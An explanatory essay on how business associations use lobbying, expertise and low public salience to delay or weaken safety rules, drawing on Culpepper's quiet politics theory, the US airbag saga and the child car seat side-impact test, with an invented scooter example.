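# How business associations shape the timing and strength of technology safety rules

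## What is a business association, and what can it change about a safety rule?

A business association is an organisation that firms set up and fund to pursue shared interests. Associations publish statistics, hold conferences and write technical guidance. Many also lobby, meaning they try to persuade legislators and officials to write the law to suit their members. Safety rules draw associations into politics because the rules cost money and usually apply to a whole industry at once. Car crash standards, duties to protect children online and requirements for artificial intelligence developers have all done so.

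A business association often cannot stop a safety rule that many people want, but it may be able to delay the rule, narrow it or weaken its enforcement. Its success seems to depend a good deal on how closely the public is watching, an idea political scientists have tested in several countries and industries.

### Trade associations and peak associations

A trade association represents the firms of one industry. In the United States, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation represents carmakers. Its members make nearly all the vehicles sold in the country, according to the *Written Testimony of John Bozzella* (2025), its president's statement to a House subcommittee. Its *About Us* page also lists battery producers and semiconductor makers as members. In the European Union, DIGITALEUROPE represents the digital industries. Its members include 109 corporations and 41 national trade associations,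 according to its *About us* page. Anfavea represents Brazil's carmakers.

A peak association speaks for business across industries. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is the best-known American case, and its *About Us* page describes members ranging from small firms and local chambers to global corporations and other associations. At EU level, BusinessEurope's *What we do* page lists 42 national business federations from 36 countries as members, so its members are themselves peak associations. Brazil has the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), which sits above state federations. The line between the two types is not sharp. The CNI speaks for manufacturers of every kind but not for banks or farms, which have their own confederations.

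### What a firm gains by lobbying through an association

The most obvious benefit of joining a business association is sharing the cost of lawyers, engineers and lobbyists. In *Competition and Political Organization*, Bombardini and Trebbi (2011) found that in American lobbying on trade policy, industries with many competing firms tend to lobby jointly, while large firms in concentrated industries more often lobby for themselves. Many associations, though, do not appear to lobby the federal government. In *Who Governs the Business Association?*, Egerod, Libgober and Thieme (2026) could match only 733 of 1,695 American business associations to the federal lobbying register at any point between 1998 and 2019. The associations with the largest budgets did most of the lobbying spending.

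An association's expertise probably matters more than its money. An official who drafts a crash test needs to know what the test will cost, how many laboratories can run it and which current models would fail. The firms know this and the official usually does not. An association collects its members' answers into a single document for the official. For *The representative capacity of interest groups*, Albareda and Fraussen (2023) interviewed leaders of 32 groups active at EU level, 23 of them business groups. The leaders described a common routine in which a working group of the most knowledgeable members drafts a position and the association's executive body approves it. The official gets real technical help, but it comes from the firms that will have to pay for the rule.

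Members also gain from speaking with one voice. Auto Innovators, the American carmakers' alliance formed in 2020, describes its purpose as being the industry's "singular, authoritative, and respected voice". Libgober and Li (2024), in *Group Talk*, give a theoretical reason why this might work. Policymakers distrust firms whose aims differ from their own, and a firm loses nothing by making a bare assertion. Libgober and Li argue that a group's assertion can be credible where the same claims from uncoordinated individuals would not be. Their argument is formal and does not measure what officials believe.

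Finally, an association lets its members oppose a rule without doing so publicly themselves. When the EU began to debate stricter limits on exhaust fumes in 2020, the so-called Euro 7 standards, Volkswagen took no public position and let the European and German carmakers' associations oppose them. Bosch, which sells parts to carmakers rather than cars to the public, lobbied in its own name. A year later, when the EU consulted on phasing out combustion engines, Volkswagen had ambitious plans for electric cars and publicly supported strict targets itself. Lobbying through an association carries little risk for carmakers because a customer who objects would have to stop buying cars altogether, not just switch brands. Associations therefore take on positions that their members would rather not defend in public.

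### Why an association struggles to agree

An association can influence a rule only if firms organise first, and Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, showed why they may not. Suppose that a rule change would save an industry $10 million and that a campaign to win it costs $1 million. If the industry has five equal firms, each stands to save $2 million, so any one of them would gain even if it paid for the whole campaign. With 5,000 equal firms, each stands to save only $2,000, and no firm will pay for the campaign. Each does best by leaving the cost to the others, since it benefits from the new rule whether it paid or not. Economists call this free riding. Olson concluded that large groups organise only if somebody forces members to contribute or offers them a separate benefit that non-members cannot have, such as credit references or technical advice. Brazil long used compulsion.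 Until a labour reform in 2017, the law required firms to pay a yearly contribution, part of which went to confederations such as the CNI.

Olson argued that trade associations have an advantage over peak associations. Most industries contain few enough firms to organise voluntarily, and he cited a count of 421 American metal-products associations in which 153 had fewer than 20 members. Peak associations represent business as a whole, a large group that has the same trouble organising as consumers or farmers. He thought this explained why single industries kept winning tariffs and tax loopholes while peak associations failed to stop progressive taxation and social-welfare laws. His evidence comes from the United States in the 1950s and early 1960s, and peak associations have had varying success since, but the mechanism does not depend on the period.

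Firms that have organised must still settle on a position. Issues that affect all members alike, or only a few of them, cause little trouble. The hard issues are those that would benefit some members and hurt others. One business-group leader told Albareda and Fraussen that about 15% of issues were difficult or very difficult. Six of the leaders said that when members could not agree, the group might take no position. Four others mentioned submitting a text that set out both the majority's view and the dissent. Safety rules can easily divide an industry in this way, because a firm whose products already pass a strict test benefits when the law forces its rivals to pass it too. The group often ends up with a position weak enough for every member to accept.

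Members do not all have equal influence in this bargaining. Egerod and colleagues obtained the founding documents of 112 American associations and found that about two-thirds give every regular voting member the same number of votes. But about 87% of the associations with data on fees charge members different amounts, and the listed companies with a seat on an association's board have more than eight times the assets of other companies in their industry. An association's "industry view" may therefore owe a lot to its largest members.

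### The stages of a safety rule

Suppose that batteries in electric scooters have started several fatal fires in a country where 60 firms sell scooters. Newspapers report the fires, and a ministry takes notice. At this first stage, an association of these firms can argue that the fires are rare or that bad chargers cause them, and it can offer a voluntary code in place of a law.

The ministry then publishes a bill, which must pass several veto points, stages at which one actor can stop or stall it. A committee chair may never schedule a vote, a second chamber may send the text back, and a court may later suspend the law. An association that opposes the bill needs to succeed at only one of these points, while the bill's supporters have to get through them all.

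When a law is adopted, it may say only that batteries must be "safe", leaving a regulator or a technical committee to decide which test counts, at what temperature and for how long. Few journalists follow this stage, and the association's engineers often know more about the matter than anyone else involved. Firms must then comply from the date of application, and the period between adoption and that date is called the lead time. In the last stage, enforcement, inspectors buy and test scooters, the regulator fines offenders, and injured people sue. An association can still press for a smaller inspection budget or a grace period without fines.

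An association's influence at each stage comes from two sources. Instrumental power comes from deliberate political action, such as lobbying, backed by expertise, contacts and money. Structural power comes from governments' fear of losing investment, jobs or growth, and it can work without any lobbying. The political scientist Tasha Fairfield has traced both in Latin America. The two often appear together. When Bozzella testified on vehicle safety, he told the subcommittee in his opening lines that the industry supports 10 million American jobs.

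If such influence goes far enough, it becomes regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators serve the regulated industry instead of the public. A regulator who grants the scooter firms six more months because the laboratories really are full has been persuaded by a good argument, not captured. Egerod and colleagues, who touch on capture while discussing whether chief executives take over their own associations, warn that scholars have often diagnosed it too quickly.

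### Telling timing from strength

A rule's timing is the set of dates on which it is proposed, adopted, applied and first enforced. Its strength is whom it covers, what it requires and what happens to those who break it. An association may get what it wants on one but not the other, so it helps to record them separately. The table compares the ministry's original plan for the scooter rule with what the country ended up with.

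| | Original plan | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | | |
| Proposal to adoption | 10 months | 16 months |
| Lead time | 12 months | 24 months |
| Application to first fine | 6 months | 12 months |
| **Strength** | | |
| Firms covered | All 60 | The 12 largest |
| Duty | An independent laboratory tests each model | Each firm tests its own models |
| Liability | Victims can sue without proving negligence | Victims must prove negligence |
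| Maximum fine | 2% of yearly turnover | $50,000 |

Firms had to comply 40 months after the proposal instead of 22. If the country buys 10,000 scooters a month, the 18-month delay added 180,000 scooters that no one had to test. The first fine came after 52 months instead of 28.

The parts of a rule's strength have no common unit, so each needs its own measure. For a firm with a turnover of $40 million, the maximum fine fell from $800,000 to $50,000, a sixteenth of the original. The effect of an exemption can look quite different depending on whether we count firms or products. The number of firms covered fell by 80%, but if the 12 largest firms sell nine in ten scooters, the rule still covers most buyers.

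Comparisons of this kind show that a rule was delayed or weakened, but not that an association caused the change, since an election or a shortage of laboratories can also delay a rule. They miss anything the ministry left out of its first draft because it expected opposition. To attribute a delay to an association, a researcher needs further evidence, such as a request for that delay in the association's submission and some sign that officials acted on it.

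Asking for a delay is especially attractive to associations whose members disagree about a rule's content. Members who want no battery test and members who could already pass one will not agree on what the test should contain, but they may well be able to sign a letter asking for another year.

### Salience and how researchers measure it

Salience is how much attention the public pays to an issue compared with other issues. People have limited time and mental bandwidth, as the political science site Good Authority points out. An issue can therefore lose salience because something else has happened, without anyone changing their mind about it. *Political Ideology and Issue Importance*, a journal article on American voters, distinguishes between the attention that important political actors give an issue and its importance to an individual. The two usual measures of salience roughly follow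 that distinction.

The first measure is news volume, the number of articles or broadcasts that mention an issue in a given month. It costs little to collect, is available for past decades and reflects sudden events, such as a fatal fire, almost immediately. But it measures what editors chose to run, and a story few people read counts as much as one that was widely discussed. The count also depends heavily on the search words. A search for "artificial intelligence" will include articles about share prices and product launches as well as safety.

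The second measure is the "most important problem" poll, which asks people to name the most important problem facing the country. It asks the public directly, but it allows only one answer, and the answers are spread across many problems. In surveys that ran up to May 2025, WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits* found that only 6.1% to 7.5% of respondents named inflation, the most common answer. A rule on scooter batteries would score about zero in such a poll before the fires and quite possibly after them. The question's wording also affects the results. In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) tried a new version of the question, which picked up more concern about global warming and the environment than the standard one.

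An important issue is not always a problem. People may care about unemployment all their lives but name it as the most important problem only when it is high. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, compared the standard question, which asks for the most important problem, with one that asks for the most important issue. The answers were very similar and mostly followed how bad things seemed at the time. Jennings and Wlezien concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive".

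The main theory of business influence holds that organised business has the advantage in what the political scientist Pepper Culpepper calls quiet politics, the making of rules on issues that few voters follow. A study of that influence therefore has to rely on imperfect measures of how closely voters follow an issue.

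## Why does business win more when the public is not watching?

Culpepper argues that "business power goes down as political salience goes up" in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, the last chapter of his book *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). The book studies the rules on company takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. In all four countries the managers of large firms got the rules they wanted, often against strong political opposition.

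Like many safety rules, takeover rules are technical, matter a great deal to firms and attract little attention from anyone else, although they do not protect anyone from injury.

### From inattention to influence

In a hostile takeover, a buyer gains control of a company against its managers' wishes, and the new owner may lay off staff or abandon earlier bargains with them. The public therefore has a good deal at stake in takeover rules but rarely pays attention to them. Even voters who have opinions about takeovers are unlikely to choose a party on that basis when taxes or schools matter more to them.

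In *The Noisy Politics of Executive Pay*, another chapter of the book, Culpepper reasons that political parties have little incentive to build expertise in a subject that voters and the media ignore. A party that challenged managers would face a hard fight and gain few votes, so parties of the left and the right tend to defer to managers.

The lawmakers who do deal with the subject depend on people who understand it. Managers know how takeover defences work and what a new rule would do to their firms. According to *Quiet politics*, a detailed review of the book, this gap in information is the managers' most basic advantage. Journalists also rely on managers for expertise and quotable remarks, so managers often influence how the press describes an issue.

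Governments also hand technical questions to expert committees and informal working groups, and managers sit on many of them. In Britain, senior managers strongly influenced the Cadbury Committee, which drew up best practices for corporate governance, the system by which owners and managers control a company. Members of such a committee can decide which options are considered well before a minister chooses between them. Morgan and Ibsen (2021) point out in *Quiet Politics and the power of business* that this arrangement also suits governments, which need the technical knowledge and want to provide a favourable environment for firms. The technical committee that chooses a test for scooter batteries in the example above would work in much the same way.

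None of this requires corruption. An official who defers to a manager may be deferring to the person who knows most, but hardly anyone else can check the advice.

### Takeover rules in four countries

Culpepper's main evidence is a comparison of the four countries from about the mid-1990s onwards. The comparison is useful because managers wanted different things in different countries. Martin Höpner (2012), a German political scientist who reviewed the book, summarizes Culpepper's explanation. Employees of large German firms had enough power to block a restructuring, so managers had little to gain from launching a hostile takeover and a lot to lose from becoming the target of one. They therefore tended to oppose a freer takeover market. Employees of large private French firms had much less power to block changes, so managers could themselves profit from hostile bids and had reason to side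 with investors who wanted liberal rules.

The outcomes followed these preferences, not the party in government. Social Democrats, for instance, readily switched sides on corporate governance in Germany, France, Sweden and the Netherlands.

In the Netherlands, the Liberal Party (VVD) wanted to make takeovers easier, and so did the organisations that lobbied for institutional investors, such as pension funds. The VVD was in government from 1994 to 2006, but a well-organised managers' lobby repeatedly defeated the reforms, as Culpepper recounts in *The Netherlands and the Myth of the Corporatist Coalition*.

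In 1997 the Peters Committee, chaired by a former chief executive, set out to write a voluntary code of good corporate governance for Dutch companies. The pension funds, the Amsterdam Stock Exchange and an association of Dutch companies that issue securities had representatives on it, but the unions did not. Dutch companies essentially ignored the committee's forty recommendations. Scholars of corporate finance treat this as a textbook failure of self-regulation, but the outcome suited the managers fairly well. Culpepper points out that their highest priority was to keep their defences against hostile takeovers, and a code that nobody could enforce did not threaten those defences.

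Japan fits the theory less neatly. Japanese companies had long relied on friendly shareholders, often other firms, that would not sell to a hostile buyer. That protection collapsed between 1996 and 2005, and the courts became the main place to settle takeover disputes. At a Tokyo seminar reported in The Japan Times' *Governance rules often spun by managers* (2007), Culpepper said that executives, with help from government bureaucrats, had played a major role in framing the public debate on hostile takeovers. In *Managers, Bureaucrats, and Institutional Change in Japan*, he notes that hostile bids had rarely succeeded but that more buyers were attempting them, and he leaves open how active the Japanese market had become. So managers seem to have influenced the new rules, but they had also lost their old protection.

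This kind of evidence can be circular, because a researcher who infers what managers wanted from what they got will always conclude that managers won. Culpepper avoids this problem by deriving managers' preferences from the power of employees inside the firm. Höpner thinks this explanation may be overstated but is partly true. He finds it more realistic that institutions and business practices shape each other over time. Even if Culpepper is right about preferences, four countries and one policy area are a narrow base for a general claim about business power, so the later statistical tests matter.

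### What happens when voters notice

Culpepper contrasts takeover rules with executive pay, which became a public issue in the United States. Once voters care about an issue, politicians can gain by taking it up, and business reporters have a reason to learn the technical details. Managers still have their expertise, but other people now have an incentive to question it.

A special issue of *Politics & Society*, introduced by Morgan and Ibsen, includes a well-documented Swiss example. After the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001, the public learned that managers who had plainly failed had been highly paid. In 2006 campaigners launched a popular initiative "against Fat-Cat Salaries", which needed 100,000 signatures. Business opposed it, but 67.9% of voters approved it in March 2013.

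But pay and takeovers differ in more than how much public attention they get. Anyone can compare an executive's salary with their own, while few people can say what a takeover defence is. Pay's simplicity as an issue may help explain both the attention and the defeat. A better comparison follows a single issue as attention to it changes. Accounting firms' conflicts of interest were obscure until the American energy company Enron collapsed. After that, the usual tools of quiet influence no longer decided the outcome. But a scandal also gives lawmakers new evidence that the old rules have failed, and some of them might have acted on it even without voters watching.

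Culpepper's more recent work with the political scientist Taeku Lee, *Billionaire Backlash* (2026), is about scandals. *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (Grossmann 2026) summarises their finding that scandals can often mobilise the public and wider interests against big business. In an interview with the European Center for Populism Studies, Culpepper compared scandals to earthquakes that release latent pressure. On this view, the anger has usually built up beforehand, and the scandal gives it a target.

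Culpepper also sorts cases by whether rule-making is formal, in institutions such as parliaments and courts, or informal, through voluntary codes, private agreements and settled habits among firms. Combining this distinction with salience gives four situations, and the table lists cases from this literature for each. In the Danish case, employers and union leaders negotiated deals out of public view. Union members rejected several of them after the media and opponents inside the unions drew attention to the people who would lose.

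| | Formal rule-making | Informal rule-making |
|---|---|---|
| **Low salience** | Dutch takeover law: managers defeated the reforms | Peters Committee code: companies ignored it |
| **High salience** | Swiss vote on executive pay: business lost | Danish labour deals: union members rejected them |

Business has the most influence when the public pays little attention and the rules are informal, because opponents have no bill to amend and journalists have no vote to report. Other groups can also benefit from quiet politics. The summary of the special issue by the Danish labour-market research centre FAOS, *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business* (2021), describes union leaders and employers in Danish export manufacturing who hold privileged places in the same political network and prefer to settle matters without politicians or voters.

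### Why expertise counts for more than donations

Culpepper argues that managers owe their influence mainly to their capacity for lobbying and to the deference of legislators, and much less to campaign donations. Donations help politicians win votes, but few votes depend on an issue the public is not watching. Politicians also know little about such an issue and have no reason to spend time learning about it, so a lobbyist who brings a workable draft can supply the knowledge and save them the time.

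The Dutch case suggests that money alone does not decide such contests. Institutional investors had plenty of money and a governing party on their side, yet they did worse than those advantages would predict. Managers had a reputation among legislators and reporters as the people who understood companies, which money could not easily buy.

Money still matters because richer associations can afford more lobbying. The takeover cases also come from Europe and Japan, so they are a poor guide to the United States, where candidates depend far more on private donations.

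### Two rival accounts

Culpepper's commentary *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021) places his theory between two others. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson describe American politics as organised combat in which economic power turns into political power, which then enriches those who hold it. In Culpepper's summary of their view, business uses its resources to crush all opposition. Torben Iversen and David Soskice hold nearly the opposite view, that business is weak in advanced capitalist democracies and that decisive voters, whose support settles elections, determine economic policy.

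Culpepper agrees with Hacker and Pierson that resources are very unequal, and with Iversen and Soskice that politicians fear voters. But voters have limited attention, so they can discipline politicians on only a few issues at a time. Groups with less money can win on those issues if they attract media coverage and public concern.

The Dutch managers' victory over a governing party is hard to reconcile with Iversen and Soskice's view. They could reply that takeover rules are a detail and that voters still decide the broad direction of policy. That may be true, but safety rules consist largely of such details. The Swiss vote on executive pay is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of Hacker and Pierson's view, although one referendum that business lost is little evidence about who gains over several decades.

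Culpepper calls the two positions a fairy tale and a dystopia, but neither pair of scholars would recognise its own view in those labels. Höpner had already complained that Culpepper's 2011 book attacked straw men. Woll objects more specifically to the combat view in *Politics in the Interest of Capital*, arguing that evidence on American lobbying contradicts it and that it applies poorly to Europe. During the financial crisis, collective inaction was one of the most promising strategies for institutions that wanted government support. Woll attributes the power of finance to the structure of advanced economies, which makes it closer to structural than to instrumental power.

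### Revisions for a noisier period

Culpepper's original data came mainly from the mid-2000s, when mainstream parties agreed on much of economic policy. By 2021 populist parties had made politics louder in many countries. Studies in the special issue found that business still did well in quiet politics, but they revised the theory in several ways.

Morgan and Ibsen stress that people create an issue's salience, so it can change. In March 2014 only 13% of British adults named Europe among their top three concerns for the next general election. After the Conservatives won in 2015 with a promise of a referendum on EU membership, Brexit became the defining issue in British politics. Technical issues are less likely to attract wide public attention, but some do, as in Denmark. Firms also influence salience. In *Beyond formal politics*, Heinrich (2024) uses the term "epistemic business power" for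 strategic communication that affects which issues and solutions policymakers, experts and the public take seriously.

Business usually prefers to avoid public attention, but sometimes benefits from attracting it. When the EU set capital requirements, meaning the amount of their own funds that banks must hold against losses, German banks persuaded other firms and trade unions that the rules would reduce lending to small and medium-sized companies. After a highly public campaign, the EU loosened the rules. Swiss business associations similarly warned that a proposed inheritance tax would destroy such companies, and voters soundly rejected it.

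British firms gave similar warnings before the Brexit referendum and failed. Their opponents, backed by much of the press, called the warnings "Project Fear". Unity seems to have made a difference, since nearly all Swiss associations were on one side while British business was split. Business loses its privileged position when the public is watching, but it can still win.

Populism also weakens the advantages business relies on in quiet politics. Culpepper quotes the Conservative politician Michael Gove, who said during the Brexit campaign that people "have had enough of experts". A politician who says this has less reason to defer to a committee of managers. Populists also attack elite networks and campaign on issues that split business. EU membership was one such issue, which large British banks and manufacturers supported while smaller firms were divided. These splits hurt peak associations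 most because their members come from every industry.

Partly for this reason, single companies such as Google, Apple, Amazon and Facebook have taken over some of the associations' role. Culpepper admits that his own work concentrated on associations and that scholars know little about how individual firms use their influence. When firms act alone, a government can play them off against one another. After the financial crisis, once it was clear that David Cameron's government would impose structural reforms on Britain's large banks, each bank concentrated on its own problems and neglected the interests they shared.

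The last change is renewed attention to structural power. Ireland built its growth on American technology companies and Hungary on German carmakers, and governments of different parties in both countries kept their bargains with these investors through the financial crisis. The companies in Ireland also depended on the government for its tax policies and its support in EU negotiations. But not every large investor had structural power. Viktor Orbán's government imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks while it continued to court foreign manufacturers. Culpepper notes that Hungary treated BMW and the bank Bayerische Landesbank very differently, though both were big German companies. An industry's warning that it will invest elsewhere probably influences a government only if the government's growth plans rely on that industry.

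### What the theory implies about delay

Culpepper's theory is mainly about whose preferences prevail, but it also makes the timing of a decision important, because public attention rises and falls. An association that faces an angry public has a reason to delay the decision until attention has moved elsewhere and parties again have little to gain from a fight. It may also accept a popular law while pressing for an expert committee to settle the details later.

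Business does not always want delay, because on a quiet issue it may be able to get the rule it prefers straight away. French managers who hoped to make hostile bids, for example, had no obvious reason to wait for liberal takeover rules. To predict whether an association will ask for more time, we need to know what its members want from the rule.

The theory also does not predict how long a delay will last, or guarantee that a noisy issue will move quickly. Swiss business lost the vote on executive pay, but the vote came seven years after the initiative was launched and twelve years after Swissair's collapse. Collecting signatures and debating the proposal in parliament took up some of that time, so business was not responsible for all of the delay.

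Businesses that wait for public attention to fade can still lose. Höpner objects that parties still matter when salience is low, because they remember their earlier fights. German Social Democrats worked out positions during a seven-year battle over cartels in the 1950s and a debate about the power of banks in the 1970s, and those positions still influenced the party after the public had lost interest. A party that commits to a safety rule after a scandal may likewise keep pressing for it after newspapers stop covering the issue.

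## How does an industry delay a safety rule, and what does delay buy it?

An association can seek delay at every stage, from before anyone proposes a rule until after it applies. Each method of delay depends on someone in government helping or at least doing nothing, and most attract little public attention.

### Eight ways to delay a rule

| Method | Who must cooperate | How visible it is |
|---|---|---|
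| Keeping the issue off the agenda | Ministers and legislators, by doing nothing | Almost invisible |
| Asking for more evidence | The regulator | Low, since it looks like ordinary caution |
| Using a veto point | One committee chair, chamber or senior official | High if there is a vote, low if there never is one |
| Prolonging consultation | The regulator | Low outside the trade press |
| Suing | A judge, or officials who wait for the judge | Moderate, mostly on the day of a ruling |
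| Winning a long lead time | Whoever drafts the final text | Low, since news stories report the rule more than its date |
| Reopening an adopted rule | The regulator, often under a new government | Low for a new date, higher for a repeal |
| Starving enforcement | A budget committee or the head of the agency | Very low, since the law stays the same |

An industry can delay a safety rule most easily when nobody is proposing one. According to *Safety Sells* (Albaum 2005), a history of airbags by a former insurance executive who admits that he is not neutral, most American safety experts blamed crashes on drivers until the 1960s. A conference that President Roosevelt appointed in 1936 concluded that better engineering would protect drivers more effectively than law enforcement, and it asked carmakers to change their designs voluntarily. Little came of the request, and Congress did not make car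 safety a federal matter until 1966.

Once a regulator is working on a rule, an association can ask it to study the question further. Regulators find this hard to refuse because they need evidence, and a court may overturn a rule that lacks it. The association does not have to supply the evidence itself. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 US government consultations about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses contained less evidence, while universities, governments and civil-society groups cited significantly more research and law. This counts against the idea that industry wins by giving officials large numbers of studies, at least in written comments. But citations are only one kind of evidence, and the count would not include anything a firm told officials in a meeting.

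An association can also look for a veto point, such as a committee chair who can block a popular rule by never scheduling a vote. This leaves no record of a vote against the rule, so the chair may not have to explain the decision.

Consultation takes time even when it doesn't change the rule. US agencies must invite comments on most proposed rules and consider them before issuing a final version, so each extended deadline or revised proposal adds months. Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 federal rules in which agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the instances where they cited a comment.

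A lawsuit delays a rule only if a judge suspends the rule or officials decide to wait for the outcome. Even an association that expects to lose may find the suit worth the legal fees.

Lead time is often the easiest thing for a regulator to concede, because factories need time to retool and the rule's written requirements stay the same. A long lead time makes it more likely that an election or a recession will come before the compliance date.

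Firms can try to reopen a rule after regulators adopt it. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted a new requirement for seat-belt warnings, with compliance dates in September 2026 for front seats and September 2027 for rear seats. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation and Volkswagen then asked NHTSA to postpone the requirement. The EU postponed parts of its AI Act after adopting it.

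Finally, a rule may apply on paper but have little effect, because the agency has too few inspectors or its head decides not to use them.

### Airbags in the United States

American carmakers and their allies used most of these methods against airbags. In 1967 the Department of Transportation required seat belts in all cars, but few people wore them. In 1969 it proposed requiring "passive restraints", which protect people without any action on their part. These were airbags and automatic belts, which fasten when the door closes. In the Supreme Court's ruling on the dispute, *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co*, White (1983) counted about 60 official notices in the requirement's history, during which the deadline moved.

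| Year of decision | When cars would need passive restraints |
|---|---|
| 1972 | All cars made after 15 August 1975 |
| 1975 | All cars made after 31 August 1976 |
| 1976 | No date (suspended) |
| 1977 | Large cars from model year 1982, all cars by model year 1984 |
| April 1981 | Large cars from September 1982 |
| October 1981 | Never (rescinded) |
| 1984 | Some cars from September 1986, all cars from September 1989 |

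Ford and General Motors had helped develop airbags, but they turned against a rule that required passive restraints. Opponents wanted the government to make people wear the belts they already had. In April 1971 Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca, who ran Ford, complained to President Nixon about safety rules in a private meeting, and Albaum records a presidential intervention and another delay in this period. Chrysler sued and lost in 1972, although the appeals court found that the Department of Transportation's test procedure was not objective enough.

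Public attention sometimes hurt the rule. For cars built between August 1973 and August 1975, the department let carmakers instead install an "ignition interlock" that stopped the engine from starting until people had fastened their belts. Most carmakers chose it, and drivers hated it. In 1974 Congress banned the interlock and gave itself the power to veto a passive-restraint rule. Two years later the transportation secretary, William Coleman, found passive restraints technically and economically feasible but suspended the requirement because he expected the public to resist it. He proposed a trial with up to 500,000 cars instead.

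Coleman's successor, Brock Adams, dropped the trial within months and issued a new rule in 1977. A federal appeals court upheld the rule and Congress did not veto it. But its first deadline was about four years away, after the 1980 election. By early 1981 the car industry was in serious difficulty, and Reagan's transportation secretary, Andrew Lewis, cited this when he reopened the rule in February. The department postponed it in April and rescinded it in October.

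NHTSA said it rescinded the rule because the rule might no longer save many lives. In 1977 the agency had expected carmakers to put airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. By 1981 they planned to put automatic belts in about 99%, and most of these belts would be easy to detach permanently, which NHTSA had allowed at a manufacturer's request. The agency concluded that it could not predict any significant rise in belt use, so a cost of about $1 billion was unreasonable. The carmakers' own choice of design had caused much of the uncertainty that led NHTSA to drop the rule.

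Insurers pay for crashes, so their interests differed from the carmakers'. The insurer State Farm and the National Association of Independent Insurers sued over the repeal. The carmakers' trade association, the Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association, argued that courts should review a repeal as lightly as a decision not to make a rule. The rule's opponents also argued that "substantial uncertainty" about a rule's benefits was enough to justify repealing it, and pointed to possible problems with airbags in small cars and to public hostility.

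The Supreme Court rejected both legal arguments in June 1983. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily when it dropped the rule without considering a requirement for airbags alone. Five also thought the agency had dismissed the benefits of detachable belts too quickly. Justice White wrote that serious uncertainty can justify declining to issue a rule, or revoking one, if the record supports that decision and the agency explains it, but that an agency cannot justify its decision merely by reciting the words "substantial uncertainty".

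The insurers' victory did not restore the old deadline. Carmakers had told NHTSA that they needed more time, and in October 1982 the agency told the appeals court that compliance before September 1985 did not seem practicable. According to a later Justice Department brief, the replacement rule of 1984 allowed a four-year phase-in from September 1986. The rule also had a "trapdoor": the requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate seat-belt laws by April 1989. Carmakers lobbied for such laws, but the states did not meet the condition.

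Opposition faded in the early 1990s, when carmakers found that driver airbags helped sell cars. In 1991 Congress passed a law requiring airbags specifically, in all new cars from September 1997 and all new light trucks a year later.

It took 14 years after the first deadline for every new car to have some form of passive restraint. In 1980 NHTSA had estimated that passive restraints in all cars would save 9,000 more lives a year. The actual number was smaller, partly because many more people began to wear belts. Carmakers caused only part of the delay, since drivers' anger and two changes of government also contributed. But each long lead time meant that the next secretary inherited a rule that had not yet taken effect and was therefore easy to change.

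### The side-impact test for child car seats

The side-impact test for child car seats took almost as long as the airbag rule, which involved two presidents and the Supreme Court, but it drew far less attention. Side crashes are especially dangerous because there is little between the child and the door, but US rules tested child seats only in simulated frontal crashes. In 2012 Congress ordered NHTSA to adopt a side-impact rule by 2014. The agency proposed one in January 2014 and adopted it in June 2022, in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Child Restraint Systems* (2022), with compliance due in June 2025.

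Manufacturers had asked for part of this wait. The ProPublica reporter Daniela Porat recounts in *The car seat industry helped delay a child safety regulation* that in October 2014 the car-seat maker Dorel Juvenile told NHTSA it would prefer the side-impact test to come out at the same time as an updated frontal test. NHTSA did not propose the new frontal test until 2020. The Juvenile Products Manufacturers Association, the industry's trade association, argued that several kinds of test would be an "undue burden" and raise prices.

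Other factors also delayed the rule. NHTSA lacked good data on how side crashes injured children, and it spent 2014 to 2016 checking whether a new child-sized dummy gave consistent results. In January 2017, President Trump ordered agencies to remove two rules for every new one, and NHTSA had no permanent head for years afterward. Porat's reporting shows that the industry wanted a delay and got one, but it doesn't show how long the agency would have taken without industry pressure.

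Advocates could have sued over the missed deadline, but nobody had by 2019, when Porat was writing. Rena Steinzor, a law professor, told Porat that they may have feared getting a very weak rule. A coalition of state attorneys general later sued NHTSA, before the agency adopted the rule in 2022.

In November 2024, seven months before the compliance date, eight manufacturers petitioned for another delay. They warned of higher prices and fewer seats in shops, and said that laboratories had too little time available on the sleds that simulate crashes. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 213a; Child Restraint Systems* (2025) granted the petition and proposed a new date of 5 December 2026. The agency had not finalised this delay when the old deadline arrived, so it announced that it would not enforce the rule until it did (NHTSA, 2025). In November 2025 it was still working on the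 final decision (National Child Passenger Safety Board, 2025), and the rule had been legally in force but unenforced for more than four months.

The standard took effect in December 2026, about 12 years after Congress's deadline. According to ABC News' *Updated federal car seat safety requirements go into effect* (2026), most large manufacturers had already met it, and the extension was meant to help smaller ones. Existing seats gave children some protection during the delay. NHTSA estimated that they already cut deaths in side crashes by 42% among children up to age three.

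### What delay is worth

The scooter firms from the earlier example sell 120,000 scooters a year. Suppose a battery rule would cost them $50 a scooter, or $6 million a year, for ten years. (All the numbers here are invented.) Their association can win a two-year delay by spending $3 million on lobbying. There is a 25% chance that the fires will fade from the news during the delay and the ministry will then adopt a weaker rule that costs the firms $2 million a year. Each year of delay, untested batteries do $15 million of harm that the rule would have prevented, and the firms pay $1 million of this in compensation.

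| Effect of a two-year delay on the firms | $ million |
|---|---|
| Compliance cost avoided (2 years × 6) | +12 |
| Chance of a weaker rule (25% × 8 years × 4) | +8 |
| Lobbying | −3 |
| Compensation to victims (2 years × 1) | −2 |
| **Net gain** | **+15** |

Riders and their neighbours bear the other $28 million of harm. The delay saves $12 million in compliance costs but causes $30 million of harm, so the country as a whole loses. The firms still gain because they bear only a fifteenth of the harm. If courts made them pay for more than $17 million of it, that gain would disappear.

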